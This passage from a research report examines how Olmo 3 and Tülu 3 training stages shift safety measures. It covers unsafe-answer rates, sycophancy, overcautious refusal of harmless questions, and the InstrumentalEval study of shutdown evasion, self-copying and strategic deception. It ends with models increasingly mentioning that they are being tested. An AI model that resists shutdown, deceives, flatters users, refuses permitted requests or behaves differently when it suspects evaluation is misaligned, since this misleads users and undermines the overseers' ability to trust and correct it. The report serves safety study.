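The same thing could easily happen in a safety study. If a base model responds to a dangerous request with rambling text, a judge may well count that as safe because the model has not complied. Once reinforcement learning has taught the model to answer questions properly, the rate of unsafe responses could rise even if the model was never inclined to refuse.

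### Ai2's runs on known data

Olmo 3's RL-Zero runs were partly a response to these issues. Ettinger and colleagues pointed out that all the leading open work on RLVR started from models with undisclosed pretraining data, so nobody could rule out that test problems had leaked into it. To remove that doubt, Ai2 chose a base model with public data and cleaned the prompts.

Training with random rewards is a simple check on that cleaning. If the model's scores had risen, leaked problems would have been a likely cause. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did not rise. Jacob Morrison, a co-author, also worked on Olmo 3.

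This makes RL-Zero a better starting point than Qwen for studying the effects of rewards. The cleaning addresses only leaked problems, though, not behaviors the base model learned from reasoning traces during midtraining.

Clay and colleagues think the choice of prompts also matters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo 3 with random rewards on either 100 maths prompts or 10,000 varied ones. They conclude that narrow training can improve a model on problems it already tends to solve, while broad training makes its output more random and its performance worse. The two sets differ in size as well as variety, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of each. If they are right, a random-reward control for a mixed run like Olmo 3 Think might produce a damaged model whose refusal rate would be hard to interpret.

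### Random rewards on OLMo base checkpoints

Results from September 2026 weaken the case that OLMo models are unaffected by random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints from OLMo 2 7B's pretraining and midtraining for 500 steps each on newly generated arithmetic word problems. They ran four seeds with true rewards and eight with random rewards at each of three representative checkpoints.

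Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, neither true nor random rewards helped, with average gains of 0.4 and 0.5 points. At the end of pretraining, true rewards added 79.5 points to a starting score of 2.5, but random rewards added 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of midtraining, the starting score was 13.5 and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Mao and colleagues call these stages "dormant", "receptive" and "autodidactic", or self-taught.

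Results in the last stage are inconsistent. Only four of the eight random-reward runs improved sharply, reaching scores between 59.0 and 77.5. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the better checkpoint gained more only because it wrote better answers. They had the last pretraining checkpoint and the first midtraining checkpoint each write a set of answers, then trained each checkpoint on each set with identical random rewards. They did 16 runs of each combination.

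| Answers written by | Average gain, pretraining model | Average gain, midtraining model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining model | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Midtraining model | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The midtraining model gained more from the same answers, so answer quality can't be the only factor, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* would suggest. Leaked problems are also unlikely to explain gains on newly generated ones.

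In another experiment, they replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5 and 23. This suggests that training can bring out a general way of answering maths questions even when the training prompts contain no questions.

The 68.5 is the best result of 32, and picking the best run requires the correct answers, which random-reward training is not supposed to use. The averages are a fairer measure and are much smaller.

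Mao and colleagues also found large improvements from random rewards in Olmo 3 7B, though the gains appeared later in midtraining than in OLMo 2. This doesn't directly contradict Ai2's result, since the problems and training setups differ. But it weakens Ai2's check, because a model can gain from random rewards without leaked problems and can also fail to gain by chance. If only half of the runs gain, as happened at the best OLMo 2 checkpoint, a single run has an even chance of showing no gain.

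### Which open replications are affected

The reward's role is most in doubt for Open-Reasoner-Zero, because all four of its models started from Qwen2.5 and two of its three headline benchmarks were MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Clipping is unlikely to have caused its gains, however, because Hu and colleagues updated the model once per batch, so there were no earlier changes in token probabilities to clip.

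Six of the ten models in SimpleRL-Zoo are also Qwen models, but the other four improved too, which makes the overall finding more credible. Zeng and colleagues reported two conflicting starting scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 52.4 and 63.6. Both fall within the range Liu and colleagues got by changing the prompt.

TinyZero also used Qwen2.5. Leaked benchmarks matter less there because its task was Countdown, but the model could still have learned to search and check during pretraining. The distilled Open-R1 model was trained with SFT, so false rewards are not an issue, but memorised problems could still inflate its scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

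Tülu 3 started from Llama 3.1, which gained little from false rewards in tests by Shao and colleagues. But Llama 3.1's pretraining data is closed, so Olmo 3 remains the better choice for a safety study.

### Controls for a safety study

The most useful control is a second run from the same base model, with the rewards shuffled within each group of answers. If two of eight answers are correct, the trainer would give the two rewards to two answers picked at random. Shuffling is better than assigning each reward by coin flip because it keeps the advantages in each group the same size, so the control differs only in which answers receive them. Researchers would then compare the safety behaviour at the same steps in both runs.

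One control run is not enough, given how much Mao and colleagues' results varied. If random rewards have a large effect in half of runs, there is a one-in-eight chance that three runs will all miss it. Three runs with true rewards and eight with shuffled rewards, each the size of Zeng and colleagues' 7B runs, would cost about $7,200 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The control for Olmo 3's RL-Zero maths model could stop after a few hundred steps, since most of the improvement in maths happened by then.

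Several cheaper checks would help too:

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Test the base model with several templates and with none | Whether the "before" score is artificially low or high |
| Count responses that neither refuse nor answer | Whether the model became less safe or just more coherent |
| Train with a reward for format alone | Whether learning to answer in the right format explains the trend |
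| Search the pretraining data for the safety prompts | Whether the model had seen the test |
| Repeat the measurement on another model family | Whether the trend is a quirk of one base model |

Researchers who can't run any training can compare Olmo 3's RL-Zero versions for maths, code, instruction-following and chat, which share a base model but have different rewards. If the same safety trend appears in all of them, the maths reward is unlikely to be the cause. If it appears only in the maths version, the cause could be the maths reward or the maths prompts. Only a run with the same prompts and shuffled rewards would separate the two.

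## Studies that compare the ends of stages

The safety studies of open releases that use the least compute involve no training. Researchers download the base model and the weights from the end of each stage, give every model the same prompts and compare the answers. If a model helps with 5% of dangerous requests after SFT and 9% after DPO, they would look for the cause of the increase in the DPO stage.

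Comparing the ends of stages works best for ruling out explanations. For example, a behaviour that is already present after SFT can't have originated in later reinforcement learning. The comparison is much weaker at explaining why a behaviour changed within a stage.

### Unsafe answers from twelve Olmo 3 models

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It tests twelve 7B models from Olmo 3: the base model, the three stages of Instruct, the three stages of Think and the five RL-Zero versions. The prompts come from two public benchmarks of harmful requests. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts in 44 categories, though a loading error removed four, and the public part of AILuminate has 1,200 prompts.

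Each model wrote one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled an answer unsafe if it gave substantive help with the harmful request. The labels in the first two columns below cover only final answers, so a Think model that wrote out dangerous details in its reasoning and then refused would count as safe. The last column uses a different judge, a version of Mistral 7B that SORRY-Bench's developers supply.

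| Model | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| RL-Zero, instruction-following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
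| RL-Zero, mix | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero, maths | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero, general chat | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |

Both main branches ended up far safer than the base model, and SFT accounted for most of the improvement. The Instruct SFT model did about as well on SORRY-Bench as three commercial systems, which scored between 3.4% and 5.5% when Latif and colleagues tested them with the same judge.

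DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches on both benchmarks. Reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. On AILuminate, reinforcement learning lowered the rate for Think but raised it a little further for Instruct, so the final Instruct model gave about twice as many unsafe answers on that benchmark as the SFT model.

#### How much of this is noise

On SORRY-Bench, 3.0% is only 13 answers out of 436. Latif and colleagues happened to run the Instruct SFT model a second time with the same settings, and got 3.9% instead of 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and 5.4% instead of 4.8% on AILuminate. Only 63% of the SORRY-Bench responses and 55% of the AILuminate responses were identical in the two runs. The second SORRY-Bench score is the same as the final Instruct model's, so with this judge the benchmark can't show that the final model is less safe than the SFT model.

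The evidence for a rise after DPO is stronger. On AILuminate, the rise is about four standard errors for Instruct and three for Think, if the two sets of answers count as independent samples. On SORRY-Bench, both rises are under two standard errors with Claude as the judge, but about 11 points each with the benchmark's own judge. The two judges' estimates of how unsafe these models are differ widely, but both show a rise.

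The change may not have been entirely bad. A model that refused every request would score 0% on both benchmarks, and the comparison includes no test of how often the Olmo models refuse harmless requests. DPO may have made the model more willing to answer in general, which would explain some of the extra unsafe answers but also mean fewer needless refusals. The preference data may also have contributed, since the Think pairs favour the larger Qwen model's response even on safety prompts. Researchers have since found a cause for part of the DPO regression by retraining, which a later section covers.

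#### Think against Instruct

Think gave more unsafe answers than Instruct at every stage. For the final models, the gap was 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 points on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). Latif and colleagues caution that the branches differ in both data and training objectives, so these gaps don't establish that learning to reason made the model less safe.

The branches are also not fully separate, because Ai2 started Instruct SFT from the Think SFT weights. The two SFT rows in the table therefore show the model before and after a second round of SFT, which omitted the long reasoning and added further safety prompts. The unsafe rate on AILuminate fell from 13.8% to 4.8%. The extra safety training could explain that fall even if reasoning did no harm.

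Some evidence suggests that reasoning itself makes answers less safe. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, using the same weights. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes in both modes, and turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 points. The smallest increase, at 8B, was not statistically significant. Part of the gap between Olmo's branches may therefore come from reasoning before answering rather than from what the models learned in training. But Alibaba trained Qwen3 for both modes, and Olmo has no such switch, so the same test can't be run on it.

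The test conditions differed too. Instruct models could write at most 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some answers before the harmful part and so made Instruct look safer. Reasoning models could write 12,000 tokens, but the judge received only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of any long text. It could have missed harmful passages in the middle of long Think answers, which would make Think look safer as well.

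#### The RL-Zero spread

The five RL-Zero models share a base model, so they are easier to compare with one another. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench still range from 10.3% to 55.7%. Maths training changed the unsafe rate little, leaving it slightly below the base model's on one benchmark and slightly above it on the other. Reinforcement learning therefore has no fixed effect on safety, and a result from a maths run is weak evidence about a chat run.

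The way answers were scored may explain the high rate for general chat. The published prompt for Olmo 3's chat judge doesn't list harmlessness among its criteria. If the RL-Zero chat run used the same prompt, a detailed answer to a dangerous request would have earned a high reward.

The low rate for instruction-following is harder to explain. The model may refuse more, or its answers may have become less useful. Ettinger and colleagues found that training on instruction-following alone made chat answers worse, and a response that follows a formatting rule but ignores the request would count as safe. Telling the two explanations apart would require reading the answers.

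Comparisons with the base model are less reliable because Latif and colleagues gave it a plain completion prompt but used chat templates for the trained models. A different prompt could change the base model's 39.0% result considerably, as with maths scores.

### Sycophancy after preference training

Several groups have used the same design to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. DPO therefore made Olmo 3 worse on two quite different safety measures.

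DPO could have this effect if the preferred responses were more sycophantic than the rejected ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined the training pairs using a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to sycophancy. It measured how much further along that direction the preferred response lay than the rejected one. For Tülu 3 8B's pairs, the difference was +0.021, with an interval from +0.018 to +0.024, so the preferred responses were more sycophantic on average.

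*Don't Blame The Preferences* also compares how much SFT and preference data was used to train the models. Tülu 3 8B was trained on 939,000 SFT examples twice and 273,000 preference pairs once, or about seven SFT examples for every preference pair, counting repeats. Even if each SFT example encouraged sycophancy only slightly, the total effect of SFT could be larger than that of DPO.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares earlier checkpoints with the finished model. On one of its measures for Tülu 3 8B, the base model scores 0.03, the SFT model 0.44 and the DPO model 0.85. For Tülu 3 70B, the scores are −0.01, 0.69 and 0.98. The scores for Olmo 3 7B also rise with each stage. Meta's chat model, which has the same base model as Tülu 3 8B, scores only 0.19. These results suggest that the finished model's particular pattern of sycophancy comes mostly from post-training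 and is largely in place before reinforcement learning starts.

A base model gets many questions wrong anyway, so it can agree with a user's mistake without being sycophantic. This complicates all such comparisons. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem by asking each multiple-choice question on its own, then in 40 different framings, each with one version that suggests the right answer and one that suggests a wrong answer, for a total of 81 prompts per question. Researchers can then see how far a suggestion moves a checkpoint away from the answer it gives without one. The study covers 13 models, including every stage of OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B.

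### Accidental habits from SFT data

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in the finished Tülu 3 and worked backwards to the data, rather than starting with a benchmark. Developers assemble post-training data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach one thing. A model can also learn accidental patterns in these chunks, such as a link between a style of question and a type of answer. Murray and colleagues call this "chunky" post-training.

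Their clearest example comes from CoCoNot, one of Tülu 3's safety datasets, which includes about 250 questions that credit someone with an invention that wasn't theirs. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example response corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject the form of the question rather than the false claim, so when asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it wrongly answers that he didn't.

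Murray and colleagues confirmed the source by training models on different amounts of this data. The models rejected true inventions less often when the training data had fewer false-invention questions, or more questions about real inventions with normal answers. They still rejected over 90% of the false claims in every case. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also made the models less likely to contradict the user, so the habit did not depend on those 250 questions alone.

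Nobody would find 250 questions among 939,000 by browsing, so the group built a tool called TURF to search for them. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, such as "uses formal vocabulary". Given a strange answer from the finished model, TURF works in three steps:

1. It picks the descriptions that best capture what is wrong with the answer.
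2. For each one, it finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses.
3. It counts which features the matching training prompts have in common, and checks which of these the user's prompt shares.

Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt is very formal. In this case, 831 of the 1,000 matches involved formal, elaborate wording in the prompt. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

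#### What later stages did to these habits

TURF searches only the SFT data, so it is useful for explaining a finished model only if habits from SFT survive the later stages. Murray and colleagues checked this on the 8B model with three habits:

- giving short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian
- writing code with no introduction when the prompt contains the phrase "Write a Python function"
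- using a particular style of maths solution when the problem has a long, elaborate framing

They measured how much more often each habit appeared with its trigger than without it after each stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR). The habits sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, but they generally didn't disappear. The group found no simple way to predict the changes.

Subtracting the rate without the trigger gives a more informative measure than a raw count. If DPO made all of the model's answers shorter, a raw count would show more short answers in Malay even if the model had learned nothing further about Malay. Few safety comparisons have a baseline like this. Researchers could create one by giving each checkpoint harmless requests alongside dangerous ones with similar wording.

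RLVR on maths problems should have discouraged Tülu 3 from using a Python library called sympy when a problem contains LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas, but it did not remove the habit. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it invents the output. In one of its maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other maths sets, and 65% of the responses use sympy. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary maths problems without changing their meaning, the finished model used sympy 50% more often and got more answers wrong.

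#### Consequences for safety tests

These results are a reason for caution about safety benchmarks, because refusals can also depend on accidental features of a prompt. Tülu 3 refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13, apparently because the responses in several of its SFT examples decline to give technical details about that phone. A benchmark whose prompts have a distinctive style could similarly measure how closely they resemble the prompts refused in one training set.

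When Latif and colleagues tested other models on reworded SORRY-Bench requests, Qwen2.5 1.5B's compliance rose from 13.1% on the original requests to 91.5% under the most effective of 20 rewordings, according to SORRY-Bench's own judge. They didn't repeat this test on the Olmo checkpoints, so some stages may look safe only for requests in the original wording. Olmo 3's data also include CoCoNot, and checking the model's stages for the inventor habit would take an afternoon.

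### Probes for truth

A stage can also change what a model represents internally. To detect things such as false statements or harmful requests, safety teams train probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations while it processes text. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) mainly studies how probe accuracy depends on model size and the amount of labelled data, but it also compares the stages of Olmo 3.

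The probe had to tell true from false statements in pairs that differ only in the answer, such as which branch of the military someone served in. An error of 0.10 means that the probe ranks a random true statement and a random false one in the wrong order 10% of the time.

| Model | Labels | Error, base model | Error, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 1,000,000 | 0.111 | 0.096 |
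| 32B Think | 1,000,000 | 0.072 | 0.062 |
| 7B Instruct | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| 32B Think | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.11 |

With a million labels, the SFT, DPO and final models were within 0.002 of each other, so the whole improvement was in place after SFT. With a thousand labels, DPO reduced the error a little further at 7B but not at 32B. A probe seems to need fewer labels on a post-trained model than on its base, which is good news for monitoring.

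Post-training reduced the error by a fairly small amount compared with earlier training. At 7B, the error fell from 0.151 at the end of the main pretraining phase to 0.111 in the released base model, more than twice as much as it fell during post-training.

SFT may also have raised the probe's accuracy without teaching the model more about what is true. Wu and Wei put every statement in a chat template and read the activations at the template's last token. A base model has been trained on little text in that format, so it may encode just as much information about truth but less of it at that token. A more accurate probe doesn't imply a more honest model either, because a model can represent a statement as false and still agree with it, as Olmo 3 did more often after DPO.

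### Why a stage is not a cause

A training stage combines several changes, so comparing the model before and after it measures their combined effect. The table below lists the AILuminate results in the order Ai2 trained the Instruct model, including its Think SFT stage.

| Step | Unsafe rate | Did the method change? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to Think SFT | 35.4% to 13.8% | Yes | Prompt template in the test; 2.3 million training prompts, 4.0% from safety datasets |
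| Think SFT to Instruct SFT | 13.8% to 4.8% | No | New prompts and responses, 5.1% from safety datasets; no long reasoning |
| Instruct SFT to Instruct DPO | 4.8% to 8.9% | Yes | New prompts; responses from other models; 10.3% from safety datasets |
| Instruct DPO to final | 8.9% to 9.8% | Yes | New prompts, none listed as safety; rewards from checkers and a judge model |

Only the second step kept the same training method, yet it changed the unsafe rate by 9 points, more than either later step. New data can therefore matter as much as a new method. The amount of safety data isn't a reliable guide to safety either, since the model became less safe in the third step even though the share of safety prompts doubled.

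At least three explanations fit that third step, and the checkpoints would look the same under all of them. DPO could make models more compliant regardless of the data, the preferred responses could themselves have been too compliant, or the SFT model could have been unusually cautious, so that almost any further training would have made it less cautious.

To separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, researchers would need to vary each independently. Starting from the same SFT model, they would train on the preferred responses with SFT in one run and DPO in another, then repeat both runs with a different set of responses. Ettinger and colleagues did half of this experiment for general ability and found that SFT and DPO on the same Qwen3 32B responses moved benchmark scores in opposite directions. Safety scores could also diverge this way.

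It is easier to keep the method fixed and change the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* did this by training the SFT model separately on each of the two kinds of pairs in Olmo 3's Instruct preference data. The large-versus-small pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than the GPT-judged pairs, so the increase after DPO depends at least partly on which pairs Ai2 chose.

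More checkpoints within a stage would help narrow down the cause of a change, although some confounding would remain. A jump early in DPO would suggest a different cause than a steady rise throughout, but comparing only the ends of the stage can't distinguish the two patterns. For this reason, the next section's study of instrumental behaviour, such as a model resisting shutdown to protect some other goal, uses more closely spaced checkpoints. Repeat runs would also help, since every Olmo 3 row above comes from a single training run.

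## Studies that follow one run step by step

A few groups have used step checkpoints from Ai2's reinforcement learning runs to see how a behaviour changes within a training stage. The most detailed safety study of these is about *instrumental convergence*. This is the argument that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and avoiding oversight, because these help with almost any goal. Reinforcement learning is a natural place to look for this tendency because it optimizes a model's behaviour towards an objective.

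### Instrumental reasoning in Olmo 3 7B Think

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested Olmo 3 7B Think after SFT, after DPO, at 13 steps of reinforcement learning and at the final release. Each checkpoint answered the same 76 prompts from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval, which cover six behaviours: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. In one prompt, the model is organizing a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. It is asked how it would handle them and is invited to include steps that people might not notice.

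Each checkpoint generated one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. GPT-4o then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. The "instrumental rate" is the share of answers that scored at least 0.5, so a change in one answer can move the rate by 1.3 percentage points.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | 95% interval | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
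| SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5 | 0.303 |
| DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7 | 0.387 |
| Step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0 | 0.368 |
| Step 75 | 40.8% | 29.0–51.3 | 0.396 |
| Step 100 | 36.8% | 26.3–48.7 | 0.366 |
| Step 125 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1 | 0.372 |
| Step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7 | 0.376 |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9 | 0.420 |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7 | 0.388 |
| Step 350 | 36.8% | 26.3–47.4 | 0.389 |
| Step 450 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1 | 0.364 |
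| Step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4 | 0.339 |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6 | 0.287 |
| Step 1050 | 18.4% | 10.5–27.6 | 0.272 |
| Step 1375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0 | 0.255 |
| Final | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7 | 0.224 |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise during DPO and early reinforcement learning, a peak near step 200, and then a decline to below the SFT level. Comparing only the SFT and final models would have missed the rise.

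The peak at step 200 is doubtful, though, because the data fit a plateau followed by a long decline about as well. Most of the rise had happened by the end of DPO, before reinforcement learning began. From then until step 450, every rate except the one at step 200 is between 34% and 41%, and step 200 stands out less in the mean scores.

#### A paired test

The intervals in the table are wide, and those for the SFT and final models overlap. But they don't account for every checkpoint having answered the same prompts. A paired test does, by counting only the prompts on which GPT-4o's verdict changed between the two checkpoints being compared.

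Between the SFT model and the final one, 13 prompts went from flagged to unflagged and 3 went the other way. If the two models were equally prone to the behaviour, each of those 16 flips would be as likely to go up as down, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven is

$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{16}{0}+\binom{16}{1}+\binom{16}{2}+\binom{16}{3}}{2^{16}} = 2\times\frac{697}{65{,}536}\approx 0.02$$

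This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Applied to the flips that Alparslan and colleagues list for other checkpoints, it gives:

| Comparison | Flips down | Flips up | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to DPO | 8 | 18 | 0.08 |
| SFT to step 200 | 6 | 22 | 0.004 |
| SFT to step 1375 | 12 | 6 | 0.24 |
| SFT to final | 13 | 3 | 0.02 |

The strong-looking result at step 200 is the highest of 13 steps, and picking the highest makes a small p-value more likely. Multiplying the p-value by 13 to correct for this gives about 0.05. That correction is probably too strict, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

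The claim that the final model is below the SFT model is also less certain than it seems. At step 1375, only 25 steps before the end of the run, the difference from SFT could easily be due to chance.

A better way to judge reinforcement learning is to compare the DPO model, where that stage began, with the final model, which doesn't require picking a checkpoint. The paper doesn't list which prompts changed between the two, but its totals set an upper limit on the p-value. GPT-4o flagged 29 answers from the DPO model and 9 from the final model. In the worst case, the two sets of prompts don't overlap, so 29 prompts went from flagged to unflagged and 9 went the other way, giving a p-value of 0.002. Any overlap would make it smaller. The fall during reinforcement learning is therefore the best-supported result in the study.

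Alparslan and colleagues used different tests, a paired t-test and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the scores. For the same comparison of SFT and final models, the abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. All four come from one-sided tests for a decrease, although the theory predicts an increase. Doubling them to cover both directions gives values from 0.018 to 0.06. The paper also fits two straight lines that meet at step 200, the observed peak, and finds a significant decline after it. Placing the join at the peak makes a decline easier to find.

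None of these tests covers every source of chance. The prompts come in six families of similar scenarios, so several verdicts could flip together. Always choosing the most likely token doesn't make answers fully repeatable, because tiny numerical differences between runs can change which token is most likely. Running the SFT checkpoint on the same prompts again would show how many verdicts flip when nothing has changed. All 16 checkpoints come from a single training run, so another seed might give a different curve.

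#### Replies cut off at 1,024 tokens

Think models often reason for thousands of tokens before answering, but Alparslan and colleagues cut off every reply at 1,024 tokens. GPT-4o must often have judged unfinished reasoning with no answer. The paper doesn't report how many replies hit the limit or whether that number changed between checkpoints.

The 1,024-token limit could have produced some of the decline. Ettinger and colleagues found that the 7B model's responses grew longer during reinforcement learning and then levelled off. A model that takes longer to work through a request may not reach a plan in its first 1,024 tokens, which would leave GPT-4o with no plan to flag. But the SFT model already wrote long reasoning, so the limit may have cut off nearly every reply at every checkpoint. In that case the comparison is fairer, but it covers only how the models begin to reason.

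Both possibilities are easy to check. Alparslan and colleagues kept the replies, so they could count how many lack the marker that closes the reasoning. Repeating the whole study with a limit of 32,768 tokens would cost about $36 in GPU time, based on the earlier estimate for a study of this size.

#### The second judge

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same replies as a check on GPT-4o's verdicts. The two models agreed 68.75% of the time on average, with a low of 55.3% at step 200 and a high of 88.2% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues call this moderate agreement and suggest that the final model's answers are easier to classify.

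The agreement figures may only reflect Gemini flagging almost nothing. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with GPT-4o only on the answers that GPT-4o left unflagged, which are 75.0% of answers after SFT and 88.2% at the end. The reported agreement equals this share at ten of the 16 checkpoints and is within three prompts of it at the others. The average gap between the two judges' scores is also almost the same as GPT-4o's average score at every checkpoint, as it would be if Gemini had given nearly every reply a zero.

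Gemini may have been much stricter, or a script may have recorded unreadable scores as zeros. Either way, the second judge can't confirm the trend, so the whole trajectory depends on GPT-4o. Agreement is low at step 200 mostly because GPT-4o flagged the most answers there.

#### Controls for prompt framing

Some prompts sound sinister and others benign, so Alparslan and colleagues checked whether tone explained the pattern. They labelled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone, 37 as serving a social good and 44 as presenting people as an obstacle. Together, the labels explained 15% of the variation in scores. The effect of harmful tone changed sign several times between checkpoints and never went much beyond 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

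Every checkpoint got the same prompts, so the prompts' tone alone can't change the average from one checkpoint to the next. Tone could matter only if later checkpoints responded to it differently.

The second control, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear classifier to predict from a prompt's 16 scores whether its tone is harmful. It then removes the direction in the scores that the classifier used, and repeats both steps until the classifier is no more accurate than always predicting the more common label. Accuracy fell from 75% to 51.3% in four rounds, while the average score at every checkpoint stayed the same to three decimal places.

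Removing four directions from raw scores would almost certainly have changed some of those averages slightly. They matched exactly, which suggests that the procedure subtracted each checkpoint's average first and added it back afterwards. If so, the averages could not have changed, however much tone mattered. Plotting the rate separately for harmful and neutral prompts would be a simpler and more informative check, and splitting the rate by behaviour would show whether one of the six drives the decline.

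#### The 32B model and possible explanations

Alparslan and colleagues also tested the 32B Think model after SFT and at the end of training. The rate fell from 35.5% after SFT (interval 25.0 to 46.1) to 22.4% in the final model (13.2 to 32.9), with 17 flips down and 7 up (exact two-sided p = 0.06). The change is in the same direction as the 7B result, but without a DPO checkpoint or any intermediate steps, the test can't show whether the rate rose first, as it did in the 7B model.

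They suggest that training with maths and code checkers gives a model little reason to seek power, and so narrows it towards other kinds of reasoning. This is plausible, but about a fifth of the prompts in the Think reinforcement learning data are chat prompts, and a language model scores the answers. It may well have given low scores to scheming or evasive answers. Testing the RL-Zero maths model on the same benchmark would show whether a maths reward is enough to lower the rate, though that run starts from a base model. A run with shuffled rewards would be a stronger test.

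The rise after DPO may simply reflect models becoming more willing to go along with requests. Many InstrumentalEval prompts come close to requesting the behaviour they test for, so a more compliant model would score worse. It would also give more unsafe answers, which did become more common after DPO in both 7B branches.

### When Olmo 3 starts to mention being tested

A fall in bad behaviour could also mean that a model has become better at recognizing tests. Reasoning models sometimes write that a request looks like an evaluation, which researchers call *verbalized evaluation awareness*. The interpretability company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Olmo 3.1 32B Think did this nearly twice as often as Olmo 3 32B Think. Refusals of harmful requests were also 3 to 18 points more common in answers that mentioned testing.

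Those two models come from different points in the same reinforcement learning run, so the increase must come from the longer training, unless it is noise. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) followed the behaviour through the rest of training. They gave each checkpoint 444 harmful requests from five benchmarks, collected eight answers to each, and used a language model to look for mentions of testing in the reasoning.

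At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the reasoning traces mentioned testing. The rate was much higher during SFT, dropped sharply after DPO, and then rose again over ten reinforcement learning checkpoints between steps 50 and 2300. The average rate across the five benchmarks grew by about half during reinforcement learning. The rate on Fortress, whose prompts are more realistic and rarely trigger the behaviour, more than doubled.

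#### Where the habit came from

The rise in SFT has a simple explanation in the data. Bharadwaj and Kirk found 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO datasets, and counted how often the responses to them mention testing:

| Response | Written by | Mentions testing |
|---|---|---|
| SFT example | DeepSeek-R1 | 21% |
| DPO, chosen | Qwen3 32B | 8% |
| DPO, rejected | Qwen3 0.6B | 1.6% |

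In a fifth of these cases, the text that SFT trained the model to imitate mentions testing, so it is unsurprising that the model learned to mention it too. However, these datasets are for the 7B model, while the checkpoints are from the 32B model.

The drop during DPO is harder to explain, because the chosen responses mention testing more often than the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because 8% is still well below 21%, so the model learned from many preferred responses that don't mention testing. That would explain a drop under SFT on the chosen responses, but the DPO objective depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and on this feature the difference favours mentioning tests. Some other difference between the two Qwen models' writing, such as length or style, probably outweighed it. Checkpoints from within the DPO stage might help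 explain the drop, but Ai2 released only the last one. Bharadwaj and Kirk are trying to rerun the stage to get more.

The reinforcement learning increase is the most interesting of the three and the hardest to trace, because Ai2 hasn't released the rollouts.

#### The first 100 steps

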